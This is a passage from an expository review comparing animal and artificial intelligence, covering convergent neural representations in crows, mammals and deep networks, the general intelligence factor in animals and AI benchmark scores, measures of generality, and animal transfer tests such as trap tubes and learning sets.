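They call such features "hard to replace" but admit that the list is speculative. One reason for caution is that pigeons also have an NCL with a dense dopamine supply, and crocodiles have a tiny one, so these features are older than the cleverness of crows and are not enough to produce it. Quantity may matter more, since crows have many more in-between neurons than pigeons or chickens do.

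Shared mistakes are some of the best evidence for shared computations, because different computations can often produce the same right answer but are less likely to produce the same errors. Güntürkün and colleagues report that young members of the crow family learn that hidden objects still exist in the same stages as children do, and make the same errors before they reach each stage. But they also describe a large difference in long-term memory. In mammals, the hippocampus and the cortex interact during sleep to store memories. Birds lack the direct connection from the hippocampus to the prefrontal region and several of the brain rhythms involved, yet some food-storing birds have outstanding memories, so birds seem to use another method.

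### Number and position in artificial networks

Artificial networks are a useful third case because they share no ancestor with either group, although their designers often borrow from biology. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, from neurobiologist Andreas Nieder's group, examined a network that had learned only to classify images. About 10% of the units in its top layers responded most strongly to particular numbers of dots, including zero. Their responses weakened gradually for neighbouring numbers and were less precise for larger ones, as in crows, monkeys and humans. About 10% of neurons in animals with no number training are also number-selective.

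Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, found number-selective units in a network that had learned nothing. They took AlexNet, an image-recognition network, randomly shuffled the weights in its filters, and showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots. Some units responded most strongly to particular numbers. The layered design of these networks, which resembles that of the visual system, seems to produce such units without training. That could help explain why newborn chicks can judge number, but it does not show that varied demands led brains and networks to the same solution. In crows, number-selective neurons are common in the NCL, but *Neurons in the Hippocampus of Crows Lack Responses to Non-spatial Abstract Categories* reports that the hippocampus lacks such responses, so not every network of neurons has them.

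Grid cells have caused a sharper dispute. Each of these neurons in the mammalian brain fires when an animal is at any of many places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern across the ground. They probably help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Several teams trained networks to do path integration and found units with similar patterns. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) even reported grid-like behaviour in networks for tasks unrelated to space. The task itself seemed to force brains and machines to the same solution.

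Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training networks under many different settings. Almost all of the networks learned to track position, but almost none developed grid-like units, the supposedly natural way to do it. The few that did were trained to reproduce signals that their designers had chosen and finely adjusted in a way that produced the grids, and even these units lacked key properties of biological grid cells. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer and other colleagues concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

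*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) reviews several newer models and is more favourable. Requiring an efficient code for position can produce hexagonal patterns by itself, but the patterns point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns them, as in the brain. However, one of the successful networks had to predict specially shaped target signals, which is the kind of choice Schaeffer and colleagues object to. The review also notes that no trained model has reproduced the mechanism that biologists think updates position, which uses cells that respond to both place and movement. Grid cells may well be a good solution to a precisely stated problem, but researchers have to specify that problem, because a network that only has to navigate will usually do so without grid cells.

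### The shared-representation hypothesis

Large models have too many units for researchers to look for one kind at a time, but researchers can instead compare how two models arrange a whole set of inputs. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that as vision and language models grow, the distances between their representations of different inputs follow increasingly similar patterns. They proposed that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato's theory that ordinary objects are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

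Their main test used 1,024 images with captions. For each image *i*, one finds the *k* nearest images according to a vision model and the *k* nearest captions according to a language model, with *k* set to 10. The score is the share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

$$s_i=\frac{\left|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\right|}{k}$$

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that with so few images, two models can agree only because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The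 two models agreed well on broad categories, even in the larger collection when the researchers widened the neighbourhood to 1% of the images. They disagreed about how items are arranged within categories, even when the captions ran to several paragraphs. In the original experiment, stronger language models matched vision models better, but recent ones don't follow that trend when researchers measure their strength by reasoning tests.

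Larger models also get higher scores on some similarity measures, even for unrelated data, because they represent each input with more numbers and have more layers to compare. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for this by shuffling which caption belonged to which image and measuring the similarity that remained by chance. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its match with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement or the distances. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is still a coarse test, so both results may reflect the same agreement about broad categories.

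*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) provides more favourable evidence. It studied networks that predict how a visual scene will change. The predictors started from three differently trained vision models and gradually moved towards a shared structure, though the architecture limited how far. This fits the idea that having to predict the same environment makes models converge. Every network in the study learned from pictures, so this is a much narrower claim than convergence across text and images.

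*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even a perfect match between two models' internal structures would not show that either represents reality, because both could have picked up the same misleading correlation. The paper suggests looking at how a model uses a representation in a task.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared how 16 language models processed 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They split each model's layers at the first point where a simple statistical test could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to take in a problem in similar ways and then process it differently.

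The high early score may be inflated, since Gröger and colleagues found that the measure behind it tends to give inflated scores. Usama and Chang also found that networks with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, against 0.612 for trained models, so much of the early agreement may come from the models' design. Some of the later disagreement may be superficial too, because each model's last layers have to prepare output in its own vocabulary, and the vocabularies differ. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so results for stronger systems might differ.

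Usama and Chang also found that in three of the four subjects, models were more alike on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most of them solved, although the difference was tiny in one of the three, common sense. Mathematics was the exception, with a similarity of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that models that succeed at arithmetic have to resemble one another because it has few correct methods, while other subjects have many. They thought of this explanation after seeing the data. If it is right, convergence depends on how many good solutions a problem has, and we can infer little about a model's method from its success in a loosely defined task.

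### The objection from the body

In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) raise a more basic objection to comparisons of this kind. They argue that comparative psychologists treat cognition as a separate stage between sensing and moving. On that view, an octopus and an ape could run the same mental process in different bodies, and researchers could adjust their tests to remove the effects of the body. Barton and Barrett think this cannot work because the brain has no clear boundary between perception and thought. Visual signals spread through much of the primate cortex, including areas also involved in working memory and judging number.

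They also cite experiments in which changing the body changes the result. In a standard test, an infant who has repeatedly found a toy in one place watches someone hide it in another. Younger infants often reach for the old place, which psychologists have taken to show that they lack a stable idea of the object. But some infants who fail will pass if they are standing or have weights attached to their arms. In another experiment, three primate species watched sleight-of-hand tricks, and how well they followed the tricks depended on how far their own thumbs could oppose their fingers. Octopuses are the extreme case, since most of their neurons are in their arms and a severed arm goes on exploring in complex ways.

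Barton and Barrett accept that different animals have independently evolved similar behaviour, but they deny that this shows a general capacity that is separable from the animals' bodies and shared between them. They would expect the underlying processes to differ as the bodies do. If they are right, examples of intelligent species do not support the premise that what evolved is general.

Crow working memory partly supports them. Its capacity limit applies separately to the left and right halves of the visual field, which would be odd if memory were a central store detached from the senses. But the same limit and the same normalization appear in a bird and a monkey with very different bodies, which their view gives no reason to expect. The infant experiments can also be read differently, since weights on the arms might interrupt a habit of reaching and so reveal knowledge the infant already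 had.

The view they criticise is a form of functionalism, which defines a mental process by the role it plays, whatever physical system carries it out. Functionalists can point to animals that cope with a rearranged body. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* describes tadpoles whose eyes experimenters had moved to the tail. Evolution had never prepared the tadpoles for such a body, and the eyes grew nerves to the spinal cord instead of the brain, but the tadpoles could still learn by sight. Their ability to learn evidently did not depend on one arrangement of the senses. However, the learning was simple, and the animals still had tadpole brains.

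Networks trained to recognise objects develop internal activity that predicts how neurons in a macaque's visual system respond, with early layers matching early visual areas and later layers matching later ones. In *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) argue that any system with limited resources has to compress what it learns. On their account, brains and networks should both end up learning regularities that stay stable as conditions change, because shortcuts that work only in some conditions need more and more exceptions. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, which is that brains and networks see similar images, do similar tasks and have similar layered designs. To separate the two explanations, they propose keeping the data and architecture fixed, varying the range of conditions during training, and measuring whether the match with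 the brain improves.

Language models do expert work without a body, which makes them the plainest counterexample to the idea that intelligence requires one. But Barton and Barrett's argument is about animals, and the models learned from text written by people with bodies. Vision and language models also differ in the fine arrangement of their inputs, which suggests that the source of information has a lasting effect. Koepke and colleagues describe this with a term from biology, *Umwelt*. It means the world as a particular animal perceives it, which is full of echoes for a bat and consists largely of warmth for a tick.

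### What shared representations would show about transfer

If, despite these doubts, large models did turn out to share a detailed representation of the world, this would show that training produces certain features whatever the starting point. That would support the claim that AI training and evolution can lead to similar results. It would also make some transfer more likely. If a model already represents the differences that matter in a new task, it only has to learn how to use them, which may take little training. The command-line training in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which improved performance on other computer tasks within ten steps, may have worked this way.

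But two models could match perfectly on the same inputs and still be unable to transfer what they learned to new tasks. A model can also contain information that it does not use. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to tell from one model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct, and then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the models shared only a little information about correctness. When Usama and Chang removed the corresponding information from the models, between 1.5% and 5.5% of the answers changed, which means the models hardly relied on it.

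Pigeons are a similar case among animals. According to Güntürkün and colleagues, they have the prefrontal-like region and solve many tasks with much the same mental steps as mammals. But they need more examples than crows do to learn an abstract rule, and they have trouble applying what they learn to new kinds of stimuli.

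## General ability as correlated performance across tasks

A pigeon that needs many examples to learn a rule might be a slow learner in general, or it might be poor at rules but good at other things. To find out, researchers can give the same birds many different tasks and look for a general factor, or *g*, in the scores. Charles Spearman first found one in 1904 in people's mental test scores. Biologists have since looked for *g* in mice, birds, fish and monkeys, and the same calculation works on AI models' test scores. An example helps because the results are easy to misread.

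### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose a laboratory tests mice on three tasks: navigating a maze, telling odours apart, and reversal learning, in which the reward moves to the other option and the animal must switch its choice. The researchers rescale the scores so that every task has the same spread and a higher score always means a better result. They calculate the correlation between scores on each pair of tasks, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together exactly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises.

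| Invented correlations | Maze | Odours | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Odours | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Reversal | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |

All three correlations between tasks are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. The researchers now give each mouse one overall score, a weighted sum of its three results, choosing the weights that make the overall scores differ as much as possible between mice. This sum is the first principal component. Its correlations with the task scores, called loadings, are 0.78 for the maze, 0.84 for odour and 0.71 for reversal. Squaring a loading gives the share of that task's variance (the standard measure of how much scores differ) that the component accounts for. The three squares average 60%, so the laboratory would report a general factor that explains 60% of the variance.

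That percentage sounds more impressive than it should. If the three tasks had nothing to do with one another, the first component would still explain a third of the variance, because it could simply follow one task. For *k* tasks that all correlate with one another at *r*, the share is

$$\text{share}=\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

and for unequal correlations with the same average it is slightly higher. With five tasks, a share of 40% needs an average correlation of only about 0.25. With twelve tasks it needs about 0.35. Human intelligence tests typically use 11 to 17 measures and animal studies often use about five, so the same percentage usually means a weaker pattern in animals.

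The rows of the original table of scores could also be species instead of individual mice, with each species' average score on each task. The factor would then describe differences between species, and researchers sometimes write it as a capital *G*. This factor and the one for individuals can each exist without the other. For example, every chimpanzee could beat every macaque at every task, even if chimpanzees with good memories were no better than other chimpanzees at using tools.

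### Mice, birds and fish

*The causes of variation in learning and behavior* describes an early study of 56 genetically varied mice on five learning tasks, including fear conditioning, odour discrimination and spatial navigation. Scores on all the tasks correlated positively, and a single factor explained 38% of the variation in scores. *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance* reports a figure of 41–42% in two further groups of 30 mice. By the formula above, the average correlation between tasks in those two groups can't have been much more than 0.27. Amici, Barney and colleagues object that the tasks in such mouse studies are basically all spatial.

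The pigeon results depend heavily on small choices. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, tested 22 birds aged 1 to 18 on a touchscreen, although not every bird completed every task. The pigeons learned to pair pictures of animals with pictures of food, followed a reward that switched between two colours, remembered a colour for up to eight seconds, and pecked a circle when it lit up. With all the tasks included, there was no general factor. Two components explained 36% and 32% of the variance, and halfway through training the faster birds tended to be worse at matching colours.

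Flaim and Blaisdell then left out the speed task because they could not separate the time a bird took to decide from the time it took to move. Every remaining measure loaded positively on the first component, which explained 44–45% of the variance. However, two of the four measures came from the same colour-memory task, and the picture task hardly loaded at all (0.25 or less). The component mostly reflects a link between remembering colours and keeping up with a switching reward. The birds did both by pecking at plain coloured circles, so there seems to be little basis for calling the component general.

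In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) tested how the choice of tasks affects whether a general factor appears. They raised 31 pheasants under the same conditions, gave them nine tasks, and used a form of factor analysis that considers only the variance shared between tasks. They found no significant factor across all nine tasks. They then analysed every possible set of six tasks, and 14 of the 84 sets produced a significant factor that explained 28–35% of the variance, so researchers who had used only one of those sets might have concluded that pheasants have general intelligence.

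Pooling many studies reduces this problem. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of tasks and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). At that average, an animal's score on one task accounts for about 3% of the variance in scores on another. They call this relatively weak support for general intelligence. Yet five tasks that all correlated at 0.185 would give a first component explaining 35% of the variance, close to the 38% from the early mouse study. Much of the apparent conflict between strong and weak results comes from reporting similar correlations in different ways.

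Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023), in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*, reply that the correlations are low because the tests are noisy. If the same animal gets different scores on different days, its scores cannot correlate strongly with anything. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two tests' reliabilities multiplied together:

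$$\rho_{xy}=\frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

A test's reliability is how well its results agree when researchers repeat it. If every test had a reliability of 0.5, correcting for this would raise the average correlation from 0.185 to 0.37. This is a reasonable objection, and the pheasants were inconsistent even on similar tasks. But researchers have to measure the reliabilities before they can make the correction, and an unreliable test may not measure any stable ability.

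The same paper is less convincing about its main subject, the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off other fish. Aellen, Burkart and Bshary (2022), in *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish*, caught 80 females and analysed the 69 that completed the tests. The fish did a reversal task, swam around a barrier to reach visible food, and learned to choose whichever plate had more squares on it. The correlations between the three tasks were 0.03, −0.05 and −0.14. The first component explained 38.5% of the variance, about as much as in the early mouse study, but with only three tasks it would have explained 33% even if the tasks were unrelated. The number task also loaded negatively on that component. Even two tests of self-control, one modelled on how the fish feed in the wild, correlated at −0.28.

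Woodley of Menie and colleagues reanalysed these data by averaging each fish's ranks on the three tasks and correlating each task with that average. All three correlations were positive, and they report a general factor that explains 29.9% of the variance. This method is mistaken because each task is part of the average and will correlate with it anyway. Three unrelated tasks would give 33%, so 29.9% is less than expected even without a general factor. They also cite better evidence from Prentice and colleagues, who found a general factor in 80 guppies. It is therefore still unclear whether fish have *g*. Aellen and colleagues call their own result preliminary because they tested one species on three usable tasks.

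### Differences within and between primate species

Within one species of monkey, the general factor seems to be real but small. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) gave 22 cotton-top tamarins 11 tasks, from retrieving hidden food to telling numbers apart. Every task loaded positively on the general factor, with loadings from 0.25 to 0.54. The squares of these loadings average about 13%, so most of the differences between the monkeys had other causes, including chance. A monkey's overall ability correctly predicted which of two animals would do better on a task 64.5% of the time, compared with 85% in an earlier analysis of different genera (groups of closely related species). This suggests that primate genera differ more in overall ability than individual tamarins do.

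The largest comparison of this kind is by Reader, Hager and Laland (2011). *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) describes it as covering 62 primate species and five kinds of behaviour: social learning, deception, tool use, innovation, and getting at hidden or protected food. A single factor explained over 65% of the variance. With five measures, this means the average correlation between them could be as high as about 0.56, far above the usual figure for individual animals.

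Amici and colleagues doubted that such comparisons could detect special skills, because the comparisons combined studies that used different methods. They assembled data on 99 animals from seven species, tested with comparable procedures on 17 tasks. The tasks covered self-control, memory, tracking food under cups that changed places, and choosing the cloth or string that would bring food within reach. Overall differences between species accounted for 17% of the variance. Another 17% came from species doing better in one area than their overall level would predict. Spider monkeys did especially well with cloths and strings, and orangutans at self-control. The great apes did not beat the monkeys overall. Differences between individuals of the same species accounted for less than 4%, and most of the rest was error.

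General and special abilities were equally important in these seven species. Different experimenters tested different species, which could have created some of the special strengths. But when Amici and colleagues reanalysed only the three monkey species, all tested by one person, the special strengths still accounted for 13%. The general part also has more than one possible explanation. Some species may have several separate skills that evolved together because the same way of life favoured them all, or most of the tasks may have drawn on a common skill such as working memory.

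### What could produce the factor

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) makes the most developed case that animals have general intelligence, defined as an ability to reason and behave flexibly. In humans, the general factor *g* typically explains about 40% of the differences in test scores. It has a clear genetic basis, correlates at about 0.72 with working memory, and predicts school and job performance better than specific abilities do. Burkart and colleagues conclude that similar factors in rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, but they want researchers to check that an animal's *g* also correlates with other signs of reasoning and flexibility, such as working memory. Studies of rodents increasingly do this, but studies of primates and birds rarely do.

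Specialised skills are not good evidence against general intelligence, because an animal could have acquired them through general learning. Some skills, called primary modules, develop automatically and serve one purpose. For example, a digger wasp interrupted while measuring a hole has to start the whole sequence again. Other skills, called secondary modules, look equally automatic, but the animal built them up through learning and practice. Adults read without effort, for example, but they had to learn how. An adult animal's performance alone therefore doesn't show which kind of skill it has.

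In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (2017), Shuker, Barrett and colleagues reject the whole inference. They call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", and accuse Burkart and colleagues of confusing a pattern of differences in behaviour with the mental processes behind it. A factor describes how individuals differ, and separate mechanisms can vary together across individuals. An animal that was well fed when young, or that carries fewer harmful mutations, may have better nerve connections throughout its brain, which would improve all its skills even if each depended on a different part. Performance on different tasks may also correlate because the tasks happen to use some of the same neural parts, as Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916.

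The absence of *g* also doesn't show that a species lacks a general learning mechanism. If every member had the same mechanism, it would cause no differences between them and so no *g*. The cleaner fish may therefore be less modular than their correlations suggest. Aellen and colleagues argue that their result at least counts against *g* being an automatic by-product of having a brain, since fish also vary in health and use the same neurons for several tasks. That is a fair point, though the evidence is limited to one species and three tasks.

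A third explanation needs neither a general mechanism nor a shared cause such as health. In the mutualism model, which Burkart and colleagues credit to van der Maas and colleagues (2006), an individual's mental processes start out independent and then help one another to develop. Better memory makes it easier to learn sequences, for instance, and knowing more sequences gives memory more to work with. In a simplified version with two skills, each one ends up at its own potential, *K*, plus a fraction *m* of the level that the other reaches:

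$$x_1=K_1+m\,x_2,\qquad x_2=K_2+m\,x_1$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$x_1=\frac{K_1+m\,K_2}{1-m^2}$$

and the mirror image of this for the other skill. Each final level now contains some of the other skill's potential. If the potentials are unrelated and vary equally, the final levels correlate at $2m/(1+m^2)$. When *m* is only 0.1, the correlation is 0.20, slightly more than Poirier and colleagues found on average in animals. Very modest help between skills would therefore be enough to produce the animal results.

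Which explanation is right matters for the argument for broad transfer. If mutualism is right, improving one skill raises the others, at least while the animal is developing. If the cause is health, training a rat in mazes does nothing for its sense of smell, however strongly the two correlate. Under mutualism, the correlations should also be weak in young animals and grow stronger as they mature, which researchers could test by giving the same animals the same tasks at several ages. Burkart and colleagues add that larger brains mature more slowly, which allows more time for improvements in one skill to raise others.

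The animal evidence so far gives only modest support to the premise that the intelligence that evolved is general. The correlations between tasks are mostly positive but low, and several mechanisms could cause them. The studies also mostly used animals that were convenient to test. None of the test batteries described above included crows, parrots, dolphins, elephants or octopuses, the animals the argument depends on.

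### A general factor among AI models

The same calculation works with AI models in place of mice and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) in place of mazes. Newer and larger language models beat older and smaller ones on most benchmarks, so a table of scores that includes both will usually produce a large first factor. This factor is more like the one found across species than the one found within a species, because the models differ in size, design and training.

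An invented example shows why such a factor need not involve a general ability. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of two parts. The first is the same for every benchmark and depends on how much computing power and data the developer could afford, while the second is specific to the benchmark. If both parts vary equally, every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.5, and with ten benchmarks the first component explains 55% of the variance. These correlations could arise even if each skill came only from its own portion of the training data, because a bigger budget pays for more training on every skill. Among models with equal budgets, the correlations would disappear.

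Other shared causes would have a similar effect. Developers train on much of the same text and copy one another's methods, and a developer that tunes its models for popular benchmarks will raise many scores at once. Several benchmarks may also test much the same thing, as Amici and colleagues suspected of the mouse tasks. Many models are further-trained versions of a few openly available ones, so a table of a hundred models may contain far fewer than a hundred independent cases.

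The choice of models can even reverse the sign of a correlation. With only the original model and the imitating copy from the experiment by Huan and colleagues, scores on mathematics and conversation are negatively correlated, because the copy improved at one and got worse at the other. Adding a much weaker model and a much stronger one would probably make the correlation positive. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) describes an older group of AI systems that had no consistent ranking. They were entrants in a video-game competition, and different algorithms were best at different games.

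A general factor also depends on models having different scores. If every leading model got nearly full marks on every benchmark, the factor would vanish, even though all the models would have very broad abilities. To learn how general one model is, researchers need a measure that does not depend on which other models it is compared with.

### Measuring how general a single system is

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a measure of generality. They call a system fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low. An assistant that can do any simple chore and nothing harder would be very general but not very capable. A program that does only advanced algebra could be the reverse.

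Let *h* be the difficulty of a task and $\psi(h)$ the share of tasks of that difficulty that the system solves. Its capability is the area under this curve:

$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

Its spread is

$$S=\sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh-\Psi^2}$$

and its generality is $1/S$. The integral in the formula for spread counts each success in proportion to its difficulty. For a given capability, it is smallest when all the successes are on the easiest tasks. The spread is then zero and the generality infinite.

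Consider two invented systems and a set of tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10.

| | Steady system | Patchy system |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at difficulty 0 to 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Solved at difficulty 4 to 6 | 50% | 50% |
| Solved at difficulty 6 to 10 | 0% | 50% |
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Capability | 5 | 5 |
| Spread | 1 | 5 |
| Generality | 1 | 0.2 |

For the steady system, the integral is 13, so the spread is the square root of 26 − 25, or 1. For the patchy system, the integral is 25, so the spread is the square root of 50 − 25, or 5. The patchy system might succeed at every level in half of all subjects and fail at every level in the other half. Its average is the same as the steady system's, but its spread is five times as large, so it is a fifth as general.

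Judging a system's generality by how evenly it scores across tasks can give the wrong answer. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two imaginary agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. One has similar scores on all six, and the other fails two of them completely. The first agent is less general, because every task contains a few problems of a type that it can never solve, however easy they are. The second agent fails only on the hard tasks.

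In real test results, generality can differ from both capability and *g*. On a test where people and programs continued series of letters, two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet were very capable but less general than most of the 48 people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but missed simple ones of other kinds. In an object-recognition task, even the worst results of humans and macaques on the easiest images were above 60% correct, which was not true of any of the six neural networks. On another benchmark, however, simple learning programs were more general than humans of similar capability. When 496 people solved mazes of varying difficulty, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some individuals were highly general.

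The measure's weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as difficult. Researchers can use a property of the task, such as how many items one has to remember, or the share of people or systems that fail it. Suppose a language model proves hard theorems but makes mistakes when counting objects in a picture. Its ability looks uneven if difficulty is based on what people find hard, but it may look almost perfectly general if difficulty is based on what similar models find hard, because counting objects then ranks as a difficult task. The unevenness that people notice in AI models therefore arises partly because people and models find different tasks hard. It still matters in practice, because people who rely on a model usually judge it by their own sense of what is easy.

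Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also suggest why evolution might favour generality. An animal with limited resources may be able to handle either two easy problems or one hard one. If all three are equally common and rewarding, the animal gains more by handling the two easy ones. But if one hard problem matters far more than everything else, as finding food sometimes does, an animal that specialises in it has the advantage.

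Their experiments measure what people, animals and programs can already do. They distinguish this from general intelligence as a potential, the capacity to learn new skills in many areas. Measuring that potential requires tests that control the learner's prior experience. Two systems could have identical curves today and differ greatly in how they cope with a task new to both.

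## How far animals carry a learned solution to new problems

In a transfer test, the experimenter trains an animal on one problem until it succeeds reliably, then changes how the problem looks while keeping the principle behind the solution. An animal that learned the principle should do well straight away, while one that only memorised what the winning choice looked like should go back to guessing, so the first few attempts after the change matter most. The experimenter also has to rule out simpler cues that happen to give the right answer in both versions.

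### Learning to learn

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys 344 problems of the same kind. Medin (1972) describes this as the first experiment designed specifically to study transfer between problems in monkeys. In each problem, the monkey chose between two objects, one of which always earned it food. After several tries with one pair, it got a new pair. Nothing about the new objects showed which one was right, so the first choice was a guess. A monkey that knew how these problems worked could then get the second choice right by repeating its first choice if it had found food and switching if it hadn't. The monkeys learned the early pairs gradually, but on later pairs their second choice was right more than 95% of the time, according to *Structure learning in action*.

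Other species seemed to do much worse, but for rats the result depended on which sense was tested. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, recounts that rats given a similar series of objects reached only about 75% correct after 78 problems. Sight is not a rat's best sense, and when other researchers used smells instead of objects, the rats improved much faster and their progress rivalled that of the monkeys.

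The amount of practice matters too. In *Going back to “basics”*, Rivas-Blanco, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) gave pairs of objects to 17 wolves and 22 dogs raised by hand. Both species learned faster with more pairs. On the fifteenth pair, they began at chance and reached about 75% correct within ten tries. Harlow's monkeys, on their ninth to sixteenth pairs, reached a little over 80% by the sixth try, so the gap after similar practice was fairly small. Pigeons in an older experiment got only about 60% of second tries right, but they had practiced on 120 problems, compared with 344 for the monkeys.

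Speed on a single problem is not a good way to rank species either. *Serial visual reversal learning in captive black-handed spider monkeys, Ateles geoffroyi* reports that spider monkeys needed 177 tries on average to learn which of two things to choose, while rats in a comparable task needed 640. Reported averages for chimpanzees include 300 and 1,260.

Harlow's monkeys learned a rule that works for any pair of objects, but only when one of the two reliably earns food. This is near transfer, though it covers many objects. *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains* describes somewhat farther transfer. Two monkeys learned to choose a different object from the one they had chosen last time, then applied the same rule to places on a screen. Harlow's monkeys also had hundreds of examples from which to work out what stayed the same. In most of the experiments below,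 animals were trained on a single problem, which makes the principle harder to find.

### The same trap in a different apparatus

In the trap-tube test, food lies in a clear horizontal tube with a hole in the bottom, and the animal has to push or pull the food out with a stick without losing it down the hole. *Trialling Meta-Research in Comparative Cognition* surveyed 116 experiments on how animals deal with physical objects, and this test was the most common task.

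In *Tubes, tables and traps*, Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares (2008) review early experiments in which capuchin monkeys had to push food out of a tube without dropping it into a hole. Only one of four monkeys had solved the task after 120 tries. When the experimenters turned the tube over, so that the hole was on top and harmless, she still avoided it. She seemed to have learned to push food away from the hole without knowing why. But adult humans also avoid the harmless hole, since there is no disadvantage to doing so. This test therefore can't distinguish understanding from habit.

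In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus* (2006), Amanda Seed, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton tested rooks with an improved trap tube. It had a working trap and a harmless one, and the rook had to move the food towards the harmless one. Seven of eight rooks learned this quickly, and all seven succeeded again when the researchers changed the harmless trap. The researchers then gave them two more versions in which no single visual feature stayed the same throughout. One female solved both, and the other six birds failed. In a follow-up, *Non tool-using rooks, Corvus frugilegus, solve the trap-tube problem*, Tebbich, Seed and colleagues gave the original tube to seven rooks. Three solved it, but none of them passed the transfer tests.

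New Caledonian crows did better on one transfer test. Three of six learned to solve a trap-tube, and all three then solved a trap-table, where the food lies on a flat surface with a hole in it. The table looks quite different from the tube, so the crows did more than recognise a familiar object. But they failed when a tube contained both a working trap and a harmless open hole. They may have learned to avoid holes in general without understanding that food is lost only if it falls out of reach.

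Martin-Ordas and colleagues tried a similar step with 20 great apes, using a tube and a U-shaped platform. Five apes solved both tasks, seven only the platform, three only the tube, and five neither. If success on one task had nothing to do with success on the other, one would expect 4.8 apes to solve both:

$$20\times\frac{12}{20}\times\frac{8}{20}=4.8$$

This is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems. The correlation between the two scores was 0.13, and with 20 animals the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.54, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link. *Assessing generalization within and between trap tasks in the great apes* (Martin-Ordas and Call, 2009) later did find positive correlations between some of four trap tasks. Martin-Ordas and Call concluded that apes know something about what traps do to moving food, but that this knowledge may not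 be abstract enough for broad analogies.

An ape may also understand a new problem but fail to apply a learned solution because handling the tool takes too much of its attention. Voelter and Call cite evidence in *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes* that apes do dramatically better on trap tasks when they don't need a tool.

### Tools in species that do not normally use them

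Rooks don't use tools in the wild, but captive rooks bent straight wire into hooks to lift food out of a tube. In Mongabay's *Rooks use tools in captivity rivaling habitual tools users such as chimpanzees* (2009), Nathan Emery, whose laboratory ran the experiments, calls this the first unambiguous evidence of insight in animals, because the hand-raised birds had never made hooks from wire and succeeded on the first try. They had already used ready-made hooks, though, so they may have known what a useful tool looked like. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) lists Goffin's cockatoos as another species that uses tools in captivity.

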